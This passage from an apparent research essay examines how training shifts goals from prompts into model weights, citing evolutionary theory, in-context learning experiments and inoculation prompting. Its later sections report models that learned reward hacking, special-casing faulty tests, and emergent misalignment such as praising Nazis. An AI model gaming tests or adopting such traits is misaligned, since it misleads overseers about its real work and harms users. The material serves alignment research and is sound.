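However, these changes make the agent more likely to go to blue after reading a sign that shows blue. If the developers removed the sign from the record and trained the agent on its remaining actions, they would teach it to go to blue without reading a sign first. That would be much closer to Lamarckian inheritance. Ordinary training keeps the sign in the record, though some of the learning may still affect how the agent responds to other signs, since its responses to different signs depend on some of the same weights.

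*Neuroevolution Arena* shows that one experiment can easily mix the two kinds of inheritance. Its simulated cells each have a small neural network with one perception layer and several decision layers. In one condition, all the layers evolve. In another, they all learn by reinforcement during the cell's life. In a third, the perception layer evolves while the decision layers learn.

In the third condition, which may sound Baldwinian, offspring with two parents inherit the average of the parents' learned decision weights, except for the final layer, which starts again from random weights. The paper calls this Lamarckian-like and says the experiment doesn't demonstrate a Baldwin effect. The program also averages updates from stored experience and applies them to all living cells of the same type, so the learning isn't confined to one cell's lifetime.

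With the smaller of two network designs, the mixed condition reached an average training fitness of about 335,000, compared with 299,000 for learning throughout and 150,000 for evolution alone. When the researchers then froze the weights and let the populations compete, evolution alone did best among the smaller networks and worst among the larger ones. These rankings are uncertain, because each condition had only three training runs and only 4 of the 15 pairings had the same winner in all three. They are still a reason to be cautious about applying results from one kind of network and inheritance to another.

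### Hiding without a population

A small calculation can show whether the hiding effect needs a population. Let a model's built-in goal be a number θ and the right goal be c. The loss is (θ − c)²/2, which grows with the distance between the two goals. If the model learns nothing during the episode, the slope that training follows is θ − c.

Now let the model take one learning step of size a within the episode, which moves its goal a fraction a of the way towards c:

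θ′ = θ − a(θ − c)

The remaining distance from c is (1 − a)(θ − c). If training scores only the goal after learning, the loss is (1 − a)²(θ − c)²/2, and the slope for the built-in goal is

(1 − a)²(θ − c)

One factor of 1 − a appears because learning has left less error to correct, and the other because a change in the starting point now makes less difference to where the model ends up.

The table shows how much this slows training down if each training step moves θ by a tenth of the slope.

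| Learning within the episode (a) | Slope compared with no learning | Training steps to halve the distance from c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | about 7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | about 27 |
| 0.9 | 1% | about 693 |
| 1 | 0% | never |

A single model trained by gradient descent can show the hiding effect even without competitors. Unless learning is perfect, the goal still becomes built in eventually, but good learning can delay this past the end of training.

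The weaker slope makes populations more varied. If log fitness is the negative of the loss, the fuller version of Grimmer's equations gives a variance around c of about μ/(1 − a) once mutation and selection balance. With a = 0.9, this is ten times the variance without learning. Many different built-in goals can then coexist in a population, whereas a single trained model has only one.

The result changes if the score includes performance before learning. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer models young birds that must learn to recognise predators and have a small chance of dying after each mistake. If that chance is 1%, a bird that makes 40 mistakes has a 67% chance of surviving childhood, while a bird that makes 10 has a 90% chance, even if both end up equally skilled.

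The birds' log fitness is a sum over their whole childhood. Grimmer shows that it matches the objective of MAML++, a variant of MAML that scores performance throughout learning instead of only at the end. In the calculation above, scoring the goal both before and after the learning step gives a slope of

[1 + (1 − a)²](θ − c)

Even when learning is perfect, the slope is θ − c, so the score before learning still puts pressure on the built-in goal. This agrees with Mayley's distinction between scoring a learner continually and scoring it only at the end.

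Now suppose the right goal is +1 in half of the episodes and −1 in the other half. If training scores only the result, the average slope is (1 − a)²θ, so the built-in goal settles at 0. Starting at 0 leaves the smallest average error after learning, even though 0 is never the right goal. If +1 is right in 90% of episodes, the built-in goal settles at 0.8, which is also never right.

### What the calculation leaves out

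In the calculation, learning changes θ, the same number that training adjusts. But a transformer's weights stay fixed during an episode, so the model may not have to move from a built-in goal to the goal in its prompt. It can also store alternatives, so if +1 and −1 are equally common, it could keep both available and choose one after reading the prompt. A midpoint between two goals may not be useful either, since an agent halfway between going to red and going to blue might reach neither.

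The calculation also treats a as fixed, although training gives a transformer its ability to learn in context. Suppose that training adjusts both θ and a, at the same rate and in very small steps, to lower the loss after learning. It can succeed either by moving θ to c or by raising a to 1, and achieving one removes the pressure for the other. The quantity (θ − c)² − (1 − a)² stays constant throughout, so the starting values of θ and a determine the result.

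A model that begins with no ability to learn (a = 0) and a goal 0.5 away from c ends up with c built in, and its ability to learn rises only to about 0.13. If its goal starts 2 away from c, the model becomes a perfect learner and the built-in goal stops 1.73 away. The numbers depend on the units and learning rates, but the example shows that two models can reach the same loss with very different built-in goals.

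This outcome depends on a perfectly reliable prompt. If the prompt contains random errors, a model that follows it completely will copy them. When the right goal never changes, the model can then reach zero loss only by building in c and no longer using the prompt. Turney similarly argues that, other things being equal, evolution will eventually replace learning with instinct in animals because instinct is more reliable. A small error rate creates only weak pressure, so in practice this change might take a very long time.

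A transformer also uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on one task can shift a goal that matters in another, even if the second task creates no pressure to change it.

### Which predictions depend on evolution

Neither the first view's central prediction nor the hiding effect requires a population. If the right goal is stable and having to work it out lowers the score, gradient descent should tend to build that goal in. When goals vary, averaging the gradients can favour a starting point that is easy to adapt, as the third view predicts.

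Harvey's permanent question marks do depend on evolution, because they became permanent when the correct alleles went extinct in those populations. Weights can't go extinct in this way, since gradient descent can raise or lower a weight whenever its gradient is nonzero. If a trained model still has to learn part of its goal in every episode, weak gradients are a more likely explanation than extinction. Historical accident can still matter through the initial weights and the order of the training data.

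The speed-up that Hinton and Nowlan described also matters less when training already has a gradient to follow, as it usually does in next-token prediction. It could still matter in reinforcement learning that rewards only complete success. An agent that never succeeds gets no useful signal, and exploring within an episode may produce its first success.

Genetic drift makes the biggest difference when learning hides all genetic differences from selection. Grimmer suggests testing whether a trait needs drift by following the most typical part of a lineage instead of a random part. In a maze where every corridor has equal fitness, the typical part never moves, while a random part wanders and almost certainly finds the exit eventually. A model trained by gradient descent is like the typical part. If it can learn its goal perfectly without losing any reward, the slope is zero, so the built-in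 goal stays where earlier training left it. Training on other tasks could still change that goal, as could weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

Suppose developers first train an agent in rooms where red is always the right colour, and then in rooms where the right colour varies but is always shown on a sign that takes no effort to read. An evolving population would gradually lose its preference for red, because mutations that weakened the preference would do no harm, but the trained agent could keep it indefinitely.

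## Evidence on when transformers move from using the prompt to using their weights

Researchers can directly observe whether training moves repeatedly learned content into the weights by giving a small transformer a task it can solve using either the prompt or what it learned in earlier training, and testing which it uses. The content in these experiments is a label, a curve or a fact, so applying the results to goals requires extrapolation.

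Biologists expect selection to favour flexible traits in changing environments only if the organism gets reliable cues about its surroundings. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same holds for transformers by varying environmental stability and cue reliability separately across 819 training runs. In each run, they trained a four-layer model for 50,000 steps.

### Stable tasks and reliable prompts

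In one task, the model saw ten points on a sine curve and had to predict another point on the same curve. A setting called α controlled how much of the curve's height and phase carried over from one training step to the next, from 0 (an unrelated curve each time) to 1 (the same curve throughout). The researchers made the prompt less reliable by adding random noise to the ten points.

The other task used Omniglot, a standard collection of handwritten characters. Each of its 1,623 characters had a hidden label, either 0 or 1. The prompt contained two labelled images, one of which showed the same character as the image the model had to label. The model could copy that label or recall the right one from training. Here α controlled how long labels stayed the same, and ρ was the probability that a label in the prompt was correct.

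Ku and colleagues applied their contradiction test to find out which strategy a model used. A score near 1 means that the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it follows its weights. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a model that follows neither can also get that score.

By the end of training, models trained on stable tasks relied on their weights. In the sine task, the score dropped steeply as α approached 1. (A subheading in the paper reverses this result, but Ku and colleagues state it correctly in their conference slides.) When the curve kept changing and the prompt contained little noise, the models relied on the prompt.

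The Omniglot models also used their weights when labels were very stable, but below α = 0.95 their strategy depended mainly on how reliable the prompt was. This may be because less stable labels changed before the models had much practice with them. Each training step used 128 episodes, so if the characters came up equally often, the model had to label each one about once every 13 steps. A label lasted 40 steps on average at α = 0.95, long enough for roughly three attempts, and 2,000 steps at α = 0.999, long enough for about 158.

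In the sine task, raising α also made the curves more alike, because each new curve is a weighted average of the last one and a random one, and averaging reduces variation. At α = 0.8, height and phase vary only a third as much as at α = 0. Some of the shift towards the weights may come from this narrower range of tasks rather than from stability over time. The same distinction applies to goals, where one goal lasting throughout training differs from many goals close to the same average.

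### When the prompt is always right

The Omniglot models differed from what evolutionary theory predicts in one case. When the labels in the prompt were always correct, the models kept using the prompt even if no label ever changed. The theory predicts that organisms in a stable environment will lose their flexibility, because maintaining it uses resources.

Ku and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may lose little or nothing by continuing to use in-context learning, or the alternative, memorising the labels, may take too much training.

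The first explanation fits Mayley's condition that selection favours an inborn behaviour only if having to learn it reduces fitness. The table shows the lowest average loss a model can reach if it uses only the prompt and accounts for how often the prompt is wrong. If the labels never change, a model that has memorised them can reach a loss of 0 in every row.

| Prompt label is correct | Lowest loss from the prompt alone |
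|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the last row, memorising the labels cannot improve on using the prompt perfectly. In the other rows, the pressure to memorise comes from errors in the prompt, not from any time or effort spent reading it. The experiment therefore tests a different pressure from the one in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where organisms lost fitness for each learning trial.

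The exception may also be temporary. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with Omniglot characters in which the prompt was also always right, but models eventually stopped using it. Most of the paper's experiments ran for 50 million steps, a thousand times as many as those of Ku and colleagues.

### Why in-context learning fades

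Singh and colleagues followed up a 2022 study that stopped training after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning still seemed secure. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of characters followed by one image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and three of the eight labelled images showed the same character as the final image. To test for in-context learning, they gave the characters new labels that the model could get only from the prompt. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss kept improving.

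Wider models and larger sets of characters slowed the decline, while making the models deeper had no consistent effect. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the experiments ran. The experiments used only two random seeds for each set-up and did not include large language models.

In-context learning can fade even when it already solves the task, which is puzzling. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the cause may be small errors that arise because a transformer's attention, the mechanism that finds relevant parts of the prompt, matches images imperfectly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested a related idea in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). The prompt usually shows a different drawing of the character that the model has to label. When they used exactly the same drawing,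 which makes matching easier, in-context learning persisted in both a 2-layer and a 12-layer model.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found another possible maintenance cost. Their one-layer transformer lost its in-context learning only if training penalised large weights more heavily in the attention part than in the part that memorises labels. In their simplified model, once in-context learning has developed, the loss is approximately

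M e^(−w) + λw²/2

Here w is the strength of the prompt's influence on the answer, M measures how much the model still has to memorise, and λ is the size of the penalty on w. With no penalty, w keeps growing and the model continues to use the prompt. With a penalty, the benefit of a large w outweighs the penalty only while M is large, so w falls towards zero as the model slowly memorises the labels and M shrinks.

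This agrees with the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues. In-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they penalised the layers associated with stored information. Developers can therefore make either strategy harder to maintain by changing an ordinary training setting, even if the task and the data stay the same. A similar penalty could affect whether a model keeps reading its goal from the prompt, although none of these researchers tested goals.

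### Switches in both directions

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the usual order as in-context learning first, followed by a gradual switch to the weights. Ku and colleagues saw this order on Omniglot when the labels never changed, and compared it to Waddington's flies. But at α = 0.8, their sine-curve models relied on their weights at first and learned to use the prompt only later, especially when the prompt contained little noise.

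Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to acquisition cost. They measured it by adding up a model's loss over the whole of training, which gives a quantity known as the prequential codelength:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, yₜ is the correct answer, and θₜ₋₁ is the weights after the previous step. A strategy learned quickly has a low total, because the loss is high for only a short time. The researchers measured each strategy in conditions that strongly favoured it. They tested in-context learning on a constantly changing task with a perfect prompt, and learning in the weights on a task that never changed, with a useless or very noisy prompt.

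In both tasks, the models started with the strategy that was easier to learn. For sine curves, this was using the weights, since a network can easily store one curve, but fitting a new curve to ten points in a prompt requires a complicated calculation. For Omniglot, it was using the prompt, since copying a label from a matching image is fairly simple, while memorising 1,623 labels takes a lot of training.

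To check that the difficulty of learning was responsible, Ku and colleagues cut the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, so that each appeared about 16 times as often. They kept α at 0.999 and used a prompt that was right 95% of the time. With all 1,623 characters, models relied on the prompt throughout. With 100, they relied on their weights at first, scoring below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt. This is good evidence that how hard a strategy is to learn affects which strategy comes first.

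It is less clear why the models with 100 characters switched, since the prompt was wrong 5% of the time and one might expect memorised labels to be better. But even at α = 0.999, each label changed about 25 times during training, and the weights would have adjusted to these changes more and more slowly as the learning rate fell. That could have made the prompt more reliable than the weights towards the end, although the experiment did not test this.

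The switch from using the weights to using the prompt is a problem for a simple version of the first view, in which models learn something in context and training then stores it in their weights. If the content is easy to store, models can learn it in their weights before they learn to use the prompt.

### How the number of tasks delays the switch

A model may take a very long time to memorise its training tasks, even when doing so lowers the loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using mixtures of tasks. In the simplest, a model sees balls drawn from one of D urns and has to predict the next ball. It can work out which training urn the balls came from, or it can estimate the urn's proportions from those balls alone. The second method also works for a new urn.

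The researchers call the first method memorising, although it also uses the prompt. The weights store the possible urns, and the prompt shows which one is in use. Goals could work the same way, with the weights storing a set of familiar goals and an instruction selecting one.

In their theory, the preference for memorising after N training steps is

log odds = γN^(1−a) ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much memorising lowers the loss, ΔC reflects how much more complicated it is, and γ and a are constants. Early in training, ΔC dominates and the model uses the simpler general method. The first term grows with training, so the model switches when

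N = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−a))

For example, if a is ½, doubling ΔC makes the switch take four times as long. Adding more urns makes memorising more complicated, and the models' switching time did grow faster than linearly with the number of urns. With enough urns, both methods give nearly the same predictions, so ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants and closely predicted the models' behaviour in this task and two others, one on regression and one on classification. Two strategies explained nearly everything the models did in these tasks, so the equation may not work as well for a language model with many strategies.

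Nguyen and Reddy also found that models are more likely to use the prompt when their training data is more varied. Their models memorised the labels if training included well under about 10,000 labelled items and learned in context if it included many more. In their account, the outcome depends on which strategy develops first, because a model that has already memorised the labels has no error left for in-context learning to reduce. Near 10,000 items, models with the same training data could end up with either strategy, depending on their random starting weights.

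### The strategy that replaces in-context learning

Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that their 2-layer models still needed the prompt after in-context learning had faded. They had trained these models on 12,800 characters, with two labelled images in each prompt.

The trained models did hardly better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but they chose it 98.7% of the time when it was attached to the wrong image. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two images, the models gave the label from training instead of the one next to the matching image. The weights stored which label belonged to which character, but the models could use this information only if the prompt included that label.

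A goal stored in this way would be easy to miss. In the room with three targets, an agent might have no target when the sign is blank but go to red whenever the sign mentions red, even if the sign says that blue is right. The silence test would suggest that this agent has no built-in goal, although the contradiction test would reveal one. Trying prompts that mention a goal without recommending it would also help.

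### Whether using the prompt speeds up storage

Ku and colleagues leave open whether early in-context learning helps a model store a solution in its weights sooner. Such an effect would be the equivalent of Hinton and Nowlan's speed-up.

Nguyen and Reddy's model suggests the opposite. Before in-context learning develops, it has no effect on how fast the network memorises. Afterwards, it slows memorising by a factor of e^w, or about 150 when w = 5. This is the hiding effect in a single trained network, because the prompt already accounts for most of the answer and leaves little error to correct.

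In 2025, Singh and colleagues showed help in the reverse direction. They trained a network on data whose labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could solve it, and the network made very slow progress. They then started again with a second layer taken from a model that had finished ordinary training and already used the hybrid strategy. This time the network learned to use the prompt quickly. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy use nearly the same second layer and differ mainly in the first.

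That second layer may have helped partly because its model had done in-context learning earlier. The researchers therefore repeated the test with second layers from models trained only on data for the hybrid strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but those taken earlier or later did not.

Here, the slower hybrid strategy, which relies on the weights, helped in-context learning to appear. Because the two share a layer, in-context learning could also help the hybrid strategy, as the Baldwin effect would predict, but Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the hybrid strategy develops faster after a period of in-context learning. They noticed that it got slightly worse for a short time and speculated that competition from in-context learning was the cause.

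A direct test would train two models on the same stable task, prevent one from using the prompt early in training, and measure how soon each can answer without the prompt. The test should include a task where success is rare at first, because the transformers in these experiments could reduce their error gradually from the start.

### Tests in language models

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar effects in language models. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested whether useful context during training reduces what a model stores. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and either none, four or all of them were on the same subject as the question.

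Models that trained with more relevant documents did better when a test question came with helpful documents. They did worse with no documents, and documents supporting a wrong answer misled them more often. This is what the hiding effect predicts, since a model has less reason to store information that it can usually find in the prompt. (Prompt distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, puts pressure in the other direction.)

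The researchers also trained the models while updating only some of their weights. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which other research links to stored knowledge, gave better results when the models had no documents. Updating only the attention layers made the models better at using helpful documents but easier to mislead.

The effect was not universal. In much smaller models trained on artificial tasks, more worked examples in the prompt made the models more dependent on the prompt for simple operations on bits and strings. Their dependence did not increase for arithmetic, and it increased for a letter-shifting cipher only with the longest prompts. Uzunoglu and colleagues think models become dependent when the prompt offers an easier solution than learning the rule. They compared models at the end of training, so their results don't show whether the information would have moved into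 the weights later.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, did follow models over time, by testing saved versions of OLMo3, a family of language models whose developers publish intermediate stages of training. In the test most like Ku and colleagues' work, the examples in the prompt swapped the labels on positive and negative film reviews, or on other familiar categories. A model could follow the examples or keep using the usual labels.

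The models went back and forth between using the prompt and using their weights throughout training, often suddenly, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed steady. On IMDB film reviews, smaller models consistently used the usual labels, while larger ones often followed the prompt.

In another test, the answers to the example sums happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model could either continue the sequence or do the next sum. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and almost 82% after 2.21 trillion. These swings show that measuring a model at only one point in training can be misleading, but they aren't evidence about storage in the weights, because the test compares two ways of using a prompt.

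Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. One more training step hardly changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings without removing them. They suspect that different strategies compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small follow-up experiment, they chose training data that favoured one strategy, and the model's behaviour became more stable.

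These results make it hard to apply the small experiments directly to language models. Ku and colleagues' models had one task at a time, so a change in strategy was easy to see. A language model learns many things at once, and Wen and colleagues found that its behaviour on one set of reviews poorly predicted its behaviour on another. A model might therefore take its goal from the prompt in one kind of task and from its weights in another, and this could change as training continued.

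### From labels to goals

These results concern labels and curves. They would extend to a goal only if it stayed the same over many updates and relying on the prompt left some error or had some other disadvantage. Both conditions seem plausible for a general aim such as giving answers that users rate highly, because that aim applies in nearly every episode and prompts often describe it badly or leave it out.

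The model would also have to act on what it stored. With labels, this is hardly a separate step, because a model that has memorised a label can give it as the answer. But a model could store the fact that most users want short answers without trying to give short answers itself. To tell the difference, researchers would need to vary the objective in training and then apply the silence and contradiction tests to the model's actions.

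If goals do follow the same pattern, a model could acquire a built-in goal early in training, before it can take one from its instructions. A single goal shared by all training episodes is more like one sine curve than like 1,623 separate labels, since the model has only one thing to store. Reading an unfamiliar goal from a prompt and working out how to pursue it is probably much harder to learn. The model could therefore acquire the built-in goal without ever having learned it in context.

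## Evidence from training with a trait supplied in the prompt

Researchers have run related experiments on traits such as speaking Spanish, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and cheating on tests. They train a model on answers that show a trait while an instruction in the prompt asks for it. Then they remove the instruction and measure how much of the trait remains. If training stores only what the prompt doesn't already supply, little should remain.

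The experiments began as a way to solve a practical problem with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Fine-tuning often teaches a model more than developers want. For example, a set of flawed coding solutions might teach it to write better Python and also to cheat. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the flawed solutions but add an instruction to cheat to every training prompt, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the method separately in October 2025.

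### Spanish, capital letters and insecure code

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also answered ordinary chat questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered the chat questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in normal letters.

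A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, but the result depended on the test prompt. After training with the Spanish instruction, it gave English answers in capitals 35% of the time under a standard prompt and 75% of the time when the prompt also asked it to be concise.

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The researchers used three sets of training answers: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. With all three, including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in training made misaligned answers much rarer.

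The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described malice in general, not insecure code. It supplied the malice, but training still had to teach the habit of writing insecure code.

What the instruction leads the model to expect matters more than its wording. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the prompt called it Alice and Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and Bob went on speaking Spanish. Without the first stage of training, the same German answers made Bob speak German too. The name Alice could inoculate the model only once the model had learned to associate it with German. (A similar test with capital letters worked less well.)

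### Which instructions work best

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of flawed training data. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted trait before training, and compared this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

| Skill to learn | Unwanted trait in the training data | Model | Correlation |
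|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | High ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Toxic language | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

A suitable instruction weakened the unwanted trait in all four cases, and the models mostly kept the skill. Instructions that brought out the trait more strongly usually worked better, but small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it were.

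When the researchers ran the coding experiment on Qwen 2 7B base, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, the result didn't fit this pattern. None of the instructions made this model cheat before training, but using them in training still reduced cheating afterwards. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) suggests that a model may quickly learn to connect the instruction with the trait during training, which reduces the pressure to learn the trait as a general habit.

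### A model of transfer between prompts

Wichers and colleagues also give a simple formula for how much of a trait remains. In simplified notation, let b be the level of the trait before training without the instruction, s its level before training with the instruction, and t its level in the training answers. Suppose training brings the model exactly to t while the instruction is present. The trait has then changed by t − s under the instruction, and a fraction k of this change carries over when the instruction is absent:

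trait without the instruction = b + k(t − s)

Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery and the training answers score 80. If k is 1, an instruction that raises the model's score to 70 before training leaves only 10 points to learn, so the model scores 20 when the instruction is removed after training. If the instruction raises the score to 90, training has to lower it by 10 points, and the model scores 0 without the instruction, below its original 10.

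To test the formula, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that combined two traits and measured eight traits afterwards, with and without the instruction. Across 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, or slightly lower where the change was large. The model learned little in these cases because the instruction left little to learn, but what it did learn carried over almost completely.

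An instruction to be brief kept the model from learning brevity, but it still learned playfulness almost as well as usual. The formula also explains why this approach sometimes fails. When the unwanted trait was playfulness and the wanted one was empathy, the instruction to be playful also made the model more empathetic. That left little empathy for the model to learn from the training answers, and it learned neither trait well.

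### Why the instruction weakens learning

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single token. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the model gives probability p to a token in the training answer that expresses the trait, the loss on that token is −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the size of the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

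If only a fraction q of the training answers contain the token at that point, the average upward push on its logit is q − p. The table compares training with and without the instruction using this difference.

| Training answers | Instruction during training | q | p | Push towards the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the trait | Absent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always show the trait | Present | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
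| The model's own, written with the instruction | Present | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The model's own, written with the instruction | Removed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the third row, the model trains on exactly what it would have written anyway, so on average it learns nothing. When Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own answers in *Conditional misalignment*, they had to work around this by discarding every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", so that the remaining answers differed a little from the model's usual output. Riché and Warncke point out that the same effect can make inoculation look better than it is. If the instruction already produces everything in the training answers, the model hardly learns anything, including what the developers wanted it to learn.

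A small push can still have a large effect if training continues for long enough. Suppose each update raises the trait token's logit in proportion to the push, by the same amount with and without the instruction, and leaves the other logits alone. By the time ordinary training has raised the probability of the trait from 0.1 to 0.9, training with the instruction has raised it to only 0.21 in prompts without the instruction. After ten times as much training, it reaches 0.63. (The formula from Wichers and colleagues would put the limit at 0.2, because it assumes equal changes in the trait's score instead of its logit.)

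In preliminary experiments on coding and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation may work less well with more training steps. They suggest a different explanation, that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

### How this differs from the hiding effect

Inoculation resembles the hiding effect because the instruction in the prompt leaves little for training to correct. In Mayley's populations, learning that carried no penalty similarly left little for selection to improve.

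But an animal affected by the hiding effect can still learn when selection acts on it, whereas an inoculated model gets the same instruction in every training example and researchers remove it before the test. The instruction also usually brings out a trait the model already has available from earlier training, while the animal learns during its life, for example how to find food.

The hiding effect can also be stronger with learning than with an instruction in the prompt. In the earlier calculation with a built-in goal θ, learning weakened the slope twice. An instruction that adds to a logit weakens the slope only once, by reducing the error, because a change in the weights still has its full effect on the logit.

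Finally, inoculation can add a connection between the instruction and the trait to the weights, which the hiding effect doesn't require. A model that behaves well without the instruction might therefore never have learned the trait, or it might have learned to show the trait only when something in the prompt resembles the instruction.

### Training without the prompt that produced the answers

The last row of the table describes context distillation (also called prompt distillation), an older technique with the opposite effect. Developers give a model a prompt, collect its answers, and then train it on those answers without the prompt.

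Removing the prompt puts the trait into the weights because, without an instruction to account for the answers, training has to make the model more likely to give such answers to the question alone. The same happens to the agent in the room if its developers remove the sign from its record.

Tan and colleagues give an example in which the answers have no obvious connection to the trait. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write roughly 30,000 lists of numbers. They then trained the original model on these lists without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training and 25% afterwards. Putting an instruction about owls back into the training prompts prevented the increase.

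The owl preference may be less like a goal than it sounds. An instruction to hate owls prevented the increase just as effectively as an instruction to love them, but an instruction to love birds did not prevent it. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned to give more weight to the word "owl".

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that training with a prompt that encourages a trait can give a model that trait even if none of the final answers show it. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing special code for the faulty one. When a prompt encouraged this, the model did it 28% of the time.

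The researchers then kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them. The model cheated less often when they left the encouraging prompt in place, as one would expect from training on honest solutions. But when they removed the prompt, it cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same type than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the solutions. Half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. This reasoning was natural after a prompt about passing tests but unusual without one, so training on it without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests more. This effect apparently outweighed the push towards honest solutions.

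This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the researchers did not train a model on the solutions alone. They used only 146 training examples and one coding task, plus a multiple-choice version of it. The effect also depended on how much a model cheated before training. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

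This suggests that if developers train a model on successful episodes but remove the instructions that set its goal, they may build the goal into the model, or at least the habit of thinking about it, even if they have checked every final answer.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both papers from October 2025 used fine-tuning on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so the calculation changes. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. If the model tries the hack with probability p, the average push towards it is

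p(1 − p)

The average push, p(1 − p), is 0.09 whether the hack's probability p is 0.1 or 0.9, so an instruction that raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't weaken the push at first. It does later, because the push shrinks as p approaches 1, whereas a model that starts at 0.1 first has to pass through the middle of the range, where the push is strongest. If the hack is rare, the instruction can speed up learning. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the push about 25 times as strong, because the model discovers the hack far more often.

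Inoculation can still work in reinforcement learning. Anthropic studied inoculation prompting in November 2025 in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its commercial models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompting reduced the emergent misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75–90%. This figure measures the spread of bad behaviour beyond the hacks, not whether the model learned to hack. A model with permission to hack can do so without learning that it is the sort of model that breaks rules, and this benefit is separate from preventing it from learning the hack.

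Two smaller studies measured the hacking itself and got different results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked almost 100% of the time with the training instruction and hardly ever without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculation prompting reduced hacking only partially and inconsistently. The average hacking rate ranged from 23% to 45% depending on the prompt, and results varied widely around each average.

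The *Countdown-Code* models had clearly learned to hack, but they used the skill only with the instruction. A low hacking rate without the instruction therefore doesn't mean that training left their weights unchanged.

### The instruction as a trigger

Riché and Warncke tested how much of inoculation's benefit comes from models learning to link traits to the training prompt. They repeated seven inoculation experiments on small models and added a control whose training prompt contained something irrelevant, such as a fact about Venus. If inoculation worked only by supplying the trait, an irrelevant prompt should have had no effect.

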